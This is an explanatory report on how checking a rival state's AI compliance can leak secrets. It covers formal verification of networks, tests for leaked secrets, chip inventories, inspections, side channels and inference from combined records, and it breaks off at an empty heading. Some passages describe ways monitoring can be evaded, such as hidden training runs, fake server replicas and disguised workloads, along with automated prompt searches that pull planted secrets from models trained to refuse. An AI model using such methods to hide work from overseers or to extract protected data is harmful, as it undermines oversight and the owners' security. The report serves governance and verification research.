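# Information Leakage in AI Verification Between Rivals, and How Restricting the Claims Limits It

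## Why checking a rival's AI can reveal more than intended

AI verification means checking whether a claim about an AI model, a computation or a facility is true. Governments and companies need it when they make promises to one another about AI but have little reason to trust each other. Evidence that shows whether a rival kept its promise also tends to reveal other information, such as how the rival trains its models, what those models can do and how much hardware it owns. A state that fears such disclosure may refuse to be checked, which may prevent an agreement.

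*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of every training run, the long computation that turns data into a working model. The coalition would set the cap in FLOP, the elementary arithmetic operations that chips perform, and check it by tracking AI chips. Actual diplomacy is far more modest. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a way for the two governments to notify each other of dangerous incidents, with no talks on technological cooperation. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, thought that whether even this channel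 lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Under a cap on training, each state would be both a prover, which lets the other side check its systems while trying to protect its secrets, and a verifier, which checks the other side and may be glad to pick up secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) plan for states that try to demonstrate their own compliance while also looking for ways around the check. The two sides have to agree on the claim, the exact statement that the check will confirm or refute, such as "this training run used less than the agreed amount of computation". Anything the verifier learns beyond whether the claim is true is excess leakage.

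Verification differs from assessment, which is an open-ended investigation of a system's properties. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with training data. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model is assessment, while confirming or refuting that the developer trained a particular model on a particular dataset is verification.

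A narrow question can still require a great deal of evidence. Reuel and colleagues describe a protocol, published by Choi and colleagues in 2023, for checking claims about training data. The verifier wants a yes or no answer, but to give it, the prover has to hand over its training data, model weights and code.

### What each side wants to hide

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training methods and code are nearly as valuable, because a rival can apply them to its own hardware and data. A state may also want to conceal what its models can do and where they fail, since an input that defeats a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker. It may want to hide the design and number of its chips, and the security systems around them. Harack and colleagues add the chips' location to this list. A verifier would like to confirm that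 every chip is where the prover declared it to be, but a military that depends on those chips will not want a rival to know where they all are.

Arms control has long faced the same conflict, called the transparency-security tradeoff. Harack and colleagues say its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information the check reveals, and what the verifier's intelligence services can already see. If spying would have revealed everything the check might reveal by accident, the check gives away nothing extra. A check that showed only compliance might avoid the tradeoff altogether. In practice, many proposed mechanisms have gone well beyond what the agreement needed. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol partly because effective checks would have required collecting information on civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade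 secrets.

To show that it has kept to a cap on training, a state can produce records of the runs it declared, but it must also show that it held no larger run in secret. Harack and colleagues point out that showing something doesn't exist can take much more evidence, and more kinds of evidence, than showing that it does. One way to provide such evidence is to account for the state's computing power. Because computing power is finite, the more of it a state accounts for, the less remains for hidden runs. But unless some device masks the details, a complete account of a state's chips also reveals its full capacity.

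### The argument for cooperating on verification

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which branches of safety research rivals could share at tolerable risk. They consider four dangers and don't claim the list is complete. Joint work may advance AI capabilities worldwide, including harmful ones, because some safety techniques also make models perform better. It may help one rival more than the other, which worries the leading state most. It may expose secrets outside AI. For instance, a joint study of how AI could be used to attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. It may also let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in a tool that both sides will rely on.

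They write that verification mostly strengthens a claim somebody has already made, rather than designing a new system or finding new facts about an old one. For example, if a state attests that a training run used a certain amount of computation and a technical method confirms it, the verifier becomes more confident in that figure, but nobody learns how to build a better model. Research on such methods should therefore do little to advance capabilities.

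Bucknall and colleagues allow an exception for some formal methods, such as model checking, in which a program searches a system's possible behaviours for violations of a written specification. The search could uncover properties that the developers had not known about, and these could benefit one rival more than the other. The paper does not spell out how, but this could happen in at least two ways. The check might show that running the model in a certain way produces far better results. If both states see this, the one that was behind may gain more, since it can use the same method to help its own models catch up. Or the check might find an input that switches off the model's safeguards, which the prover could then fix but the verifier could use in an attack.

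Bucknall and colleagues argue that in many areas the parties can limit the claims, and the information being verified, to what they all already know. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allow observation flights that use certified sensors with a fixed resolution.

The restriction is best read as requiring that both states know what the prover has declared (which run, which quantity, which limit), while only the prover knows whether the declaration is true. If both already knew that the run stayed under the cap, neither would need a check. On this reading, the restriction limits the question but does not specify what evidence the prover must supply to answer it. The Open Skies comparison supports a different safeguard, a limit on the instrument. Even then, a photograph at the permitted resolution can show the observing state something it did not know.

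Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification mechanisms, along with shared protocols and best practices, to be "less-challenging areas for international cooperation" than shared infrastructure or model evaluations. They based this ranking on reasoning about each area and measured no leaks. They also did not weigh the benefits of each area, and they add that rivals need not avoid the two more challenging ones.

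They worry about evaluations because the tester often needs techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own systems. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Exchanging written procedures would fall on the safer side of the ranking, but exchanging the testing techniques themselves might not.

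### Who knows the property before the check

The argument is sometimes about properties the developer doesn't know and sometimes about properties all parties know. Judging leakage requires specifying exactly who knows what beforehand, because each case needs a different protection.

Often the prover knows what secret it wants to keep, so it can name the secret, bargain over it and design the check around it. Even so, the check may require access to what the prover is hiding. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company whose AI has designed a drug molecule. A prospective partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. An independent laboratory test requires a sample, and anyone with a sample can work out the structure, which is the trade secret.

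To protect known secrets, cryptographers use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Chiesa and colleagues agree for ordinary computations, and cite systems that audit private models in this way. But they also prove that when a check has to consult an outside source, such as a physician or a laboratory test, no zero-knowledge method works for every case, however much time the verifier has. Their proof of this limit uses an idealised source that gives random answers.

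One solution is for the source to attach a cryptographic signature to each answer. Every check that relies on those answers can then be done in zero knowledge, under a standard cryptographic assumption, but both sides must trust the signer, who sees the questions. Adding up the operations in a training run is an ordinary computation that needs no signer, whereas deciding whether a model is dangerous may need a human judge, and the two states would have to agree on one.

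Sometimes a check can reveal a property that neither side knew about. When researchers began telling language models to "think step by step", the models did much better on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues mention this as an evaluation technique, but it also shows how large the effect of an undiscovered property can be. A prover cannot list a property it doesn't know about among the secrets to protect. Restricting the claim does help here, because a check that only counts operations doesn't test the model's behaviour and so wouldn't uncover a hidden ability. If the parties do agree to a search of the model's behaviour, the risk depends largely on who runs it and who sees the output first.

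The hardest leak to guard against is a property that the verifier can infer without the prover realizing it is exposed. Reuel and colleagues report an example from outside treaty verification. Some developers let users see a language model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next word. Researchers showed that these scores are enough to recover the model's hidden dimension, a detail of its internal design that the developer may regard as proprietary. Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear how serious a threat this is in practice.

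The other example is LAION-5B, a public dataset that lists the web addresses of images. If its curators simply deleted the addresses of harmful images, anyone could find those images by comparing the old list with the new one.

Restricting the claim offers little protection here, because the leak comes from the material that accompanies the answer. A state might prove a narrow statement about one training run and attach records that looked harmless to its own engineers. The verifier can combine them with satellite images, purchase records or knowledge from its own laboratories. This collateral inference is an example of the mosaic effect, in which individually harmless pieces of information reveal something sensitive when combined. The prover cannot tell in advance what the verifier will combine these records with.

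This danger is easy to overstate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a human inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without an array of tools. But Bucknall and colleagues mention that an inspector sent to certify the amount of computing hardware could still learn what security systems the site uses. How much leaks therefore depends heavily on what the inspector is allowed to look at, bring in and take away.

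### Research, joint development and use

Bucknall and colleagues judge *research* into verification favourably, but some of the leaks they describe, including the inspector's, arise only when someone applies a finished method to a real site. Researching a method, jointly developing a tool and using that tool expose different information.

At the research stage, a rival can learn how a verification method works without learning anything about a particular model or data centre. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps compute hashes, short fingerprints that commit the operator to the data without showing it. An auditor can later select some of the fingerprints and demand that the operator send the underlying data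 to a privacy-preserving facility, which checks it for compliance. Developing a demonstration device would, by the paper's estimate, cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Building such a device together would expose more. Engineers on both sides would have to know something about the equipment it attaches to, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that hardware-based mechanisms could require deep knowledge of technology a state regards as sensitive. They suggest that designs that don't depend on the type of AI chip could ease this problem somewhat. The device doesn't handle real traffic from real models until the parties connect it to a working data centre. After that, the prover has to worry about secrets it knows about, properties nobody has found, and inferences it hasn't foreseen.

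A state can thus accept joint research and still refuse to let a rival's device into its data centres. Current proposals for US-China work are mostly closer to joint research than to installing devices. The think tank IFP recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity for verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the aims of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims" and what would make joint research and development trustworthy to both sides. They describe some of the available mechanisms as more mature than others, and expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry.

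## How formal verification and testing uncover unknown properties

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, or finding a counterexample where it does not. Bucknall and colleagues warn that it could help a rival. Whether it could depends on what these methods can find and how much of that the verifier sees.

### Model checking

A model checker takes a model of a system, which describes the states the system can be in and the steps between them. The user also writes a specification, a precise statement of what must always or never happen. The checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible step from each state it reaches until no new states appear. If no reachable state breaks the specification, the checker has proved that the model meets it. Otherwise it returns the sequence of steps that led to the violation.

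A model checker can test the design of an airlock whose two doors must never be open at the same time. There are four combinations of open and closed doors. Starting with both closed, the checker tries every button in every order. It either proves that no sequence of presses opens both doors at once or returns a sequence that does, which the engineers may never have thought of trying. The proof covers only the model of the airlock, so it means little if the real doors behave differently. The search also grows quickly, because each extra door doubles the number of combinations.

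In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a computer security protocol, a fixed exchange of messages that lets two computers confirm each other's identity. Each computer sends the other a fresh random number, encrypted so that only the intended recipient can read it, and the recipient proves its identity by sending the number back. Nobody broke the protocol for 17 years, and researchers published a supposed proof that it was correct. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Gavin Lowe used a model checker called FDR to show that the protocol was incorrect.

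Lowe's model contained an honest initiator, an honest responder and an intruder. The intruder could intercept, replay and forge messages, but could decrypt only those encrypted with its own public key. The specification allowed the responder to accept a session with the initiator only if the initiator had taken part in a session with the responder. FDR compared the sequences of events the model could produce with those the specification allowed. It found a sequence of eight events after which the responder accepted the intruder as the initiator. A similar check of the responder's identity found no violation.

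Lowe repaired the protocol by adding the responder's name to the encrypted part of one message. FDR found no attack on the new version, but it had searched only a small system with one initiator and one responder, each taking part in a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. According to *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017), protocol security is undecidable when the number of sessions has no limit, which means that no program can settle the question for every protocol and that tools for that case may never finish.

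FDR's output spelled out the attack message by message. The protocol was public, so both its users and their enemies could learn of the flaw. If two rivals had instead run the check on a protocol that only one of them used, the other could have followed the output to impersonate the protocol's users until its owner replaced it.

Lowe had already described the attack in an earlier paper, so the 1996 study does not establish whether a person or the tool found it first, but it does show that a general-purpose tool could find it. Most early automated work on cryptographic protocols had concentrated on special-purpose tools, as Meadows noted in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, which compares Lowe's analysis with one done using such a tool. A rival that obtains an accurate description of a system may therefore be able to search for faults in it without a joint check.

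### What a tool can return about a neural network

A neural network's inputs are often continuous numbers, so a program cannot try them one at a time. Tools for networks use their mathematical structure instead. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = max(0, x1 − x2) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Each "max" is a ReLU, a common building block that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once the tool assumes which ReLUs are active, meaning that they pass a positive number through, the formula becomes linear and easy to analyse:

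- Both active: y = 1 − 2·x2
- Only the first active: y = x1 − x2
- Only the second active: y = 1 − x1 − x2
- Neither active: y = 0

Suppose the prover claims that y never exceeds 0.5. The claim is false, because y = 1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The tool could return a single bit, "false", or the input (1, 0), from which the verifier learns how to trigger the failure. Some tools can disclose more. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that a tool called NNV can construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property. In this example, that set contains every input for which x2 is below 0.25 and x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.5, about 9% of all possible inputs.

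Now suppose the prover claims that y never exceeds 2. This is true, but the tool may reveal more. Many tools prove such claims by calculating a bound on the output and comparing it with the claimed limit. In this network the first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so y cannot exceed 1. If the tool prints that bound, the verifier learns the true maximum, although it asked only whether y could exceed 2. Developers usually welcome the extra detail. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) mentions as an advantage that tighter bounds give "a more informative picture of the model's robustness". But when the verifier is a rival, the extra detail is excess leakage.

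Hiding the bound does not help much if the verifier may keep asking yes-or-no questions. Once it knows that y can exceed 0.5 but not 2, it can ask whether y stays below 1.25 (yes), 0.875 (no) and 1.0625 (yes). It then knows that the maximum lies between 0.875 and 1.0625, and each further question halves the range.

A one-bit answer is also hard to trust. Kaulen and colleagues describe an annual contest between verification tools in which the organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the answer "violated" only from a tool that supplies a working counterexample. They have reason to be strict, since one tool in the 2025 main track gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a counterexample. A state accused of breaking an agreement would also want evidence, and the simplest evidence is an input for which the claim is false.

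### How large a network the tools can handle

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks use another aircraft's position, heading and speed to compute whether the drone should keep its course or turn gently or sharply to either side. Engineers were considering the networks, which needed less than three megabytes, as a replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes.

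Each network has 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination of active and inactive ones could mean checking 2^300 cases. Reluplex avoids most of them. It searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing some ReLUs to hold inconsistent values and correcting them one at a time. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case for a ReLU only if that ReLU keeps needing correction. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve all the others.

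The team tested ten properties. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise the drone to keep its course in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft held in 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property tested on a single network.

Two properties failed. The first failed in 35 networks, which could rate keeping course as the worst option even when the other aircraft was far away. The team later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The second failed in one network, whose advice in one situation differed from the original lookup table. The search for this failure took about 11 hours, and simulations had already revealed the discrepancy. The developers planned to retrain the network.

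Katz and colleagues also used repeated yes-or-no queries to measure robustness, which is how far an input can change before the advice changes. For one input, they narrowed this distance to between 0.025 and 0.05, much as the verifier narrowed the maximum of y. Their program used rounded arithmetic, so they did not claim its results were fully guaranteed.

The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller ones in the contest. The largest network in 2025 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Many of the problems concern only small changes to one input, so these figures can give too generous an impression. For example, a proof that a classifier still recognises one photograph after slight changes does not apply to other photographs.

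Progress is much slower on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The contest's vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had cut them down to two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. The next year's results, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), still include many problems from this benchmark that most tools could not solve.

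The main obstacle to formally verifying a transformer is attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight the model gives each token, a small piece of text or of an image. Attention calculates a score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, so changing one score changes all the weights. Verification tools replace softmax with a simpler approximation, which may be too loose to prove anything.

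Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found an exact solution to one part of this problem. They proved that when a tool has only a range for each token's score, the worst case always occurs with each score at either the top or the bottom of its range. With K tokens there are 2^K such combinations, but after sorting the tokens by their effect on the result, the tool needs to check only K + 1 of them. On small networks that tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, this method raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and smaller changes to the images, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. In a separate test on artificial data, the method proved nothing once there were 32 or more tokens, and a language model may have to handle thousands.

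Language models also make the specification hard to write. A rule about aircraft positions can be stated in numbers, but nobody has a formula for "never gives dangerous advice". The contest's text benchmark avoids the problem by checking a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the tools do not check that model.

Bucknall and colleagues call formal methods "severely underdeveloped and inadequate" for language models and complex autonomous agents. Researchers are trying other approaches. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes matching types of transformer to simpler, well-understood models of computation, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) pursues bounds on probabilities. Neither approach yet offers a routine way to prove what a leading language model will do on every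 prompt.

### Finding one leak and ruling out all of them

For now, most knowledge of how language models fail comes from testing. Testing can show that a fault exists far more easily than it can show that there are none. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study this difference for models that hold a secret. They use "leak" to mean an output that reveals the secret, rather than something a verifier learns from a check.

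A single prompt can prove that a model leaks, since anyone with access to the model can run the prompt and look at the output. Proving that the model never leaks means covering every permitted prompt, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete, while certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. A leak therefore always has short evidence that is quick to check, but the absence of leaks has no such evidence in general unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

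These results describe the worst case. A program can quickly certify some simplified attention models, though a second layer of attention across the whole prompt can make the task hard again. Claims can also be harder to refute when a model chooses its words partly by chance. One leak shows that the probability of leaking is above zero, but it may not refute a claim that the probability stays below 1%.

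To measure how much ordinary testing misses, Feng and Stiller trained two open models from the Qwen3 family to memorize made-up 16-character secrets and refuse to reveal them. They built prompts from four components with eight options each, which gave 4,096 prompts per secret, and ran all of them. Of 48 pairs of a secret and a trained model, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. A tester who tried only 256 of the prompts, chosen at random, would on average have missed every leak in 41% of those 30 pairs.

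Random testing can miss leaks because some pairs leaked on very few prompts. If w of N prompts leak and a tester tries B of them at random, the chance of missing every leaking prompt is C(N − w, B) / C(N, B), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one leaking prompt among 4,096, a tester who tries 256 will miss it about 94% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would take 3,892 tests. If a tester tries 256 prompts and finds no leaks, up to 46 of the 4,096 could still leak, at 95% confidence.

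The verdict also changed for one of the 48 pairs when Feng and Stiller processed prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time. Kaulen and colleagues report a similar problem in their contest, where some counterexamples worked on one type of hardware and failed on another because of rounding. Rivals who want a reproducible verdict might therefore have to specify the hardware and settings in the claim, and a state may regard those details as secret.

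### Whether a check can make a rival more capable

Bucknall and colleagues cite one reference for their warning about model checking and describe no case in which it revealed a useful ability. Lowe found faults, as did Katz and colleagues, but neither result provides such a case. The closest to a new behavioural insight was that the ACAS Xu networks tended to repeat their previous advice, which made them easier to understand but no better at avoiding collisions.

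Finding a fault can still lead to a better system. Lowe's counterexample led to a corrected protocol, and developers can make a network more robust by training it on inputs that fool it. A rival that sees the fault can improve its own system this way only if that system has a similar fault.

A successful proof may be worth more. Regulators may refuse to approve a collision-avoidance network, however well it performs, until someone shows that it gives no dangerous advice. A proof could remove that obstacle, and Bucknall and colleagues count greater suitability for deployment among the ways safety research can advance capabilities. But this gain goes to the network's owner. A rival gains only if it learns to use the verification tool on its own systems, and that risk comes from sharing the tool rather than its result.

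Formal verification tends to find faults because most specifications describe what must not go wrong. When the specification is a claim of inability, however, a fault can also be a newly discovered ability. For example, if the prover claims that no prompt can make its model produce a certain kind of design, a prompt that produces one reveals both a fault in the safeguards and the ability itself. Existing tools cannot search every possible prompt for a large language model, so testing is more likely than formal verification to find such a prompt.

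A rival may value a fault as much as a new ability. It may need chips, data and engineers to use the ability, but only one input to exploit the fault. The first counterexample can also make others easier to find. Feng and Stiller tried a search that favoured prompt components from earlier leaks. Within 256 tests, it typically found about 28% of a pair's leaking prompts, against an expected 6% for random selection. It was no better than random selection at finding a first leak. A tool that reveals a counterexample may therefore save an attacker the hardest part of the search.

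The prover needs the counterexample to repair the fault, but the verifier only needs to know that the claim failed. Sending the counterexample only to the prover would keep it confidential, but the verifier would then have to trust the tool's verdict. Even if the prover repairs the system immediately, copies already in use may remain vulnerable.

Open-ended evaluation is more likely to reveal new capabilities, because the evaluator can pursue any promising result instead of testing one written property. Feng and Stiller's experiments give a rough idea of how much persistence helps. In a separate test, an automated search repeatedly rewrote its prompts, building on the ones whose outputs matched more of the secret. On average, 82% of the secrets remained hidden after 16 queries per secret, and 51% did after 256. The experimenters had planted these secrets, so the search extracted known information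 rather than discovering new abilities. But an evaluator can use the same approach to find out how well a model performs when someone tries hard to get the best from it.

In a comparison of 30 pairs, the open-ended search failed to recover 15 secrets, ten of which leaked somewhere in the fixed set of prompts. But it recovered one secret that had not leaked on any of the 4,096 prompts when the model ran them one at a time. The more important difference for a prover may be that a verifier running an open-ended search sees every partial success.

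## What inspections and monitoring records disclose beyond compliance

Formal methods cannot yet prove much about a leading AI model, so proposals for international agreements rely mostly on access to buildings, people and records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven would send inspectors to data centres, and seven would keep a registry of where AI chips are. Most of this evidence concerns hardware and staff, so it is more likely to show a rival how the other side builds its AI than to uncover an ability the developer had missed.

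### Visits and interviews

A visit to a data centre can show whether the declared chips are there and whether the site holds any others. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors might match each chip's identifier to the declared inventory, look for signs of tampering, read activity logs and check that the site follows agreed security rules. That last check could also help a rival break into the site.

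*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that anyone monitoring a limit on training could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its training. The paper does not explain how, but inspectors might, for example, see rows of idle chips beside an unfinished electrical substation, which would suggest that the state is short of power rather than chips. Empty racks with power and cooling already in place would show how much capacity it could add at short notice.

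The records a company provides before an inspection may disclose as much as the inspection itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the United States could inspect American chips that companies have sold abroad. Before each visit, the company would hand over its serial numbers, shipping records and a map of the facility or its racks. Inspectors would then photograph the equipment and upload the pictures, marked with time and place, to a government database.

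The risk of fraud pushes inspectors to look more closely. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out non-working replicas of servers, with serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should physically probe the equipment to confirm that it works. A rival's inspectors would want the same freedom to handle the machines.

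Inspectors could instead stay out of the building and name a few chips at random by serial number. The owner would then have a day or two to ship them to a nearby embassy. A chip that arrives in time was probably still in the country. However, this gives the verifier physical access to the chip. That hardly matters if the verifier's own companies designed it, as with American exports, but a state that designs its own chips would be giving a rival a sample to take apart.

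Interviews can expose a training run that the records conceal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. A group that large would struggle to tell the same false story. But interviewees may also reveal secrets. An engineer who explains why a run took four months rather than three may have to describe a method that failed, which would save a rival the trouble of trying it. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. However, people can rehearse answers to questions they expect, which makes it harder for interviewers to find contradictions.

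### Chip inventories

An inventory shows how many chips a state has and where they are, so the verifier can work out whether enough computing power is unaccounted for to carry out a large run in secret. How much the inventory discloses depends on what a rival already knows. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the data centres that house only 15% of the chips. An inventory would therefore disclose much more about where most chips are than about who owns them. Intelligence agencies could probably find more sites than Epoch AI, which looked only for large ones. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 chips.

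Another way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known place send it a signal and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that this method might reveal only a chip's general location. Using more servers narrows the area, so the two sides would have to agree on how many to use and where to put them.

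A regularly updated inventory discloses more than a one-time count. Daley notes that patterns of availability and outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. If a state's inventory showed ten times that rate, a rival could infer that something was wrong with the chips or with how the state was running them.

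### Power, network and usage records

If inspectors know how much electricity reaches a data centre, they can roughly estimate how many operations its chips performed. An estimate far above what the declared runs needed may point to a hidden run.

Such measurements can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. A verifier that ran such a classifier continuously could see roughly when each training run started and stopped. The accuracy figure comes from cooperative settings where nobody was disguising the work, and Ansari knows of no study that measures how often power monitoring alone raises false alarms.

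Scher and Thiergart think classifying workloads this way would be difficult if a state were trying to hide them. It would be easier if the verifier could briefly see the code to learn what known workloads look like. A method that seems unobtrusive may therefore need very intrusive access to set up. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, have a similar drawback. According to Baker and colleagues, they are useful only if the data is unencrypted or the prover shares the key.

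Cloud companies already keep usage and billing records, and an auditor can use them to calculate how much computation a customer used. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

computation = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × running time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips actually reach. Suppose a laboratory ran 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. The total is 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds × 10,000, or about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the limit is 10^26, the laboratory has complied, and the verifier needs to know nothing more.

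But an auditor who does this calculation also sees the four numbers behind it. Utilisation may be the most sensitive, because it reflects how well the laboratory's engineers organise training. A rival that reaches only 30% on the same chips would learn that it could get a third more computation from its own hardware. Reporting only the total would hide the utilisation figure, but Avellar and Grunewald want cloud companies to support each total with billing and utilisation records.

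### Code review and hardware attestation

Reviewing a developer's code can show whether it is running the software it declared, but it also reveals the training method, which few developers would let a rival see. Baker and colleagues describe a less direct check, in which secure computers repeat random segments of the declared run and compare the results. Nobody on the verifier's side has to read the code, but the prover must still load its code and data onto computers that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart call such computers "a tall order".

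With hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a certificate of what it ran. The certificate might confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data. It could identify the code and data by their fingerprints alone, so the verifier would see neither. But the number and dates of the certificates would show how often the laboratory trains models.

Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* that a certificate is evidence that certain code ran, but not that the code kept the right information secret, so a program that leaks data can still have a valid certificate.

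### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended route by which information escapes. Suppose an electronic lock is meant to reveal only whether a four-digit code is right, but it checks the digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong one. Someone who tries all ten possible first digits will find that one attempt takes slightly longer, because the lock went on to check the second digit. Repeating this for each position reveals the code within 40 attempts, rather than up to 10,000.

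Kotevska and colleagues report how long communication took when several participants trained a shared AI model on one supercomputer, each using its own data and combining its results with the others' in rounds. As the number of participants grew to 96, communication time per round rose from about 33 seconds to 275. The increase came from participants waiting longer for one another, not from larger messages. Someone who could see only when each round ended might therefore be able to estimate how many were taking part. Kotevska and colleagues stress that the measurement shows this channel for leaking information exists, but that nobody has yet shown an attacker could use it to work out who took part.

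Experiments have demonstrated side channels between users who share a machine with several AI chips. This could matter if a verifier's software ran on the same machine as the prover's other work.

### Collateral inference

Collateral inference can start from information that the prover disclosed on purpose. Daley argues that a series of compliance statements could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine these statements with satellite images, hiring and publications to estimate when the laboratory will finish its next model.

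Under an agreement, a laboratory receives a notice each time it finishes a large training run. The notice contains only a date and the word "compliant". In one year the laboratory receives six, dated 15 January, 5 March, 30 April, 18 June, 10 September and 20 November. It released new models on 26 March and 20 August, and a rival wants to know when the next one is coming. The notices alone do not settle this, because some of the runs may have been experiments. But the rival has other sources:

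- **Publications.** In a paper, the laboratory mentions that it tests each model for about two months before release. The March release therefore probably came from the run that ended in January, and the August release from the one that ended in June.
- **Satellite images.** Infrared images show that the laboratory's largest data centre ran unusually hot before the January, June and November notices, but not before the others. The November run was probably another major one.
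- **Hiring.** In December the laboratory advertises for extra customer-support staff to start in late January.

The January run led to a release ten weeks later, and the June run led to one after nine weeks. If the November run follows that pattern, the next release will come between 22 and 29 January, and the rival can hurry to release its own model first. The estimate rests on only two earlier releases and could easily be wrong. Without the notices, though, the rival would have had to guess from satellite images when each run ended.

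The agreement could instead call for one quarterly notice covering all the runs. That would hide most of the dates, but a violation might go unreported for up to three months. Daley points out that detecting a banned run is too late to serve as a warning once the laboratory has finished and copied the model.

A prover would find it hard to check every combination of records in advance, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of records. Twenty records can combine in more than a million ways. Kotevska and colleagues suggest examining only combinations that share an observer or a channel, which makes the task manageable for the sources the prover knows about.

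The danger also grows over time, because a rival can reanalyse stored data with better tools. Power readings that now reveal only that a data centre was training a model might later reveal what kind. Daley recommends limiting how long the verifier keeps data and giving the prover evidence of how the verifier handled it. But the verifier may need old records to test later declarations, and it would be very hard for the prover to confirm that no copy remains.

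### Human inspectors and code

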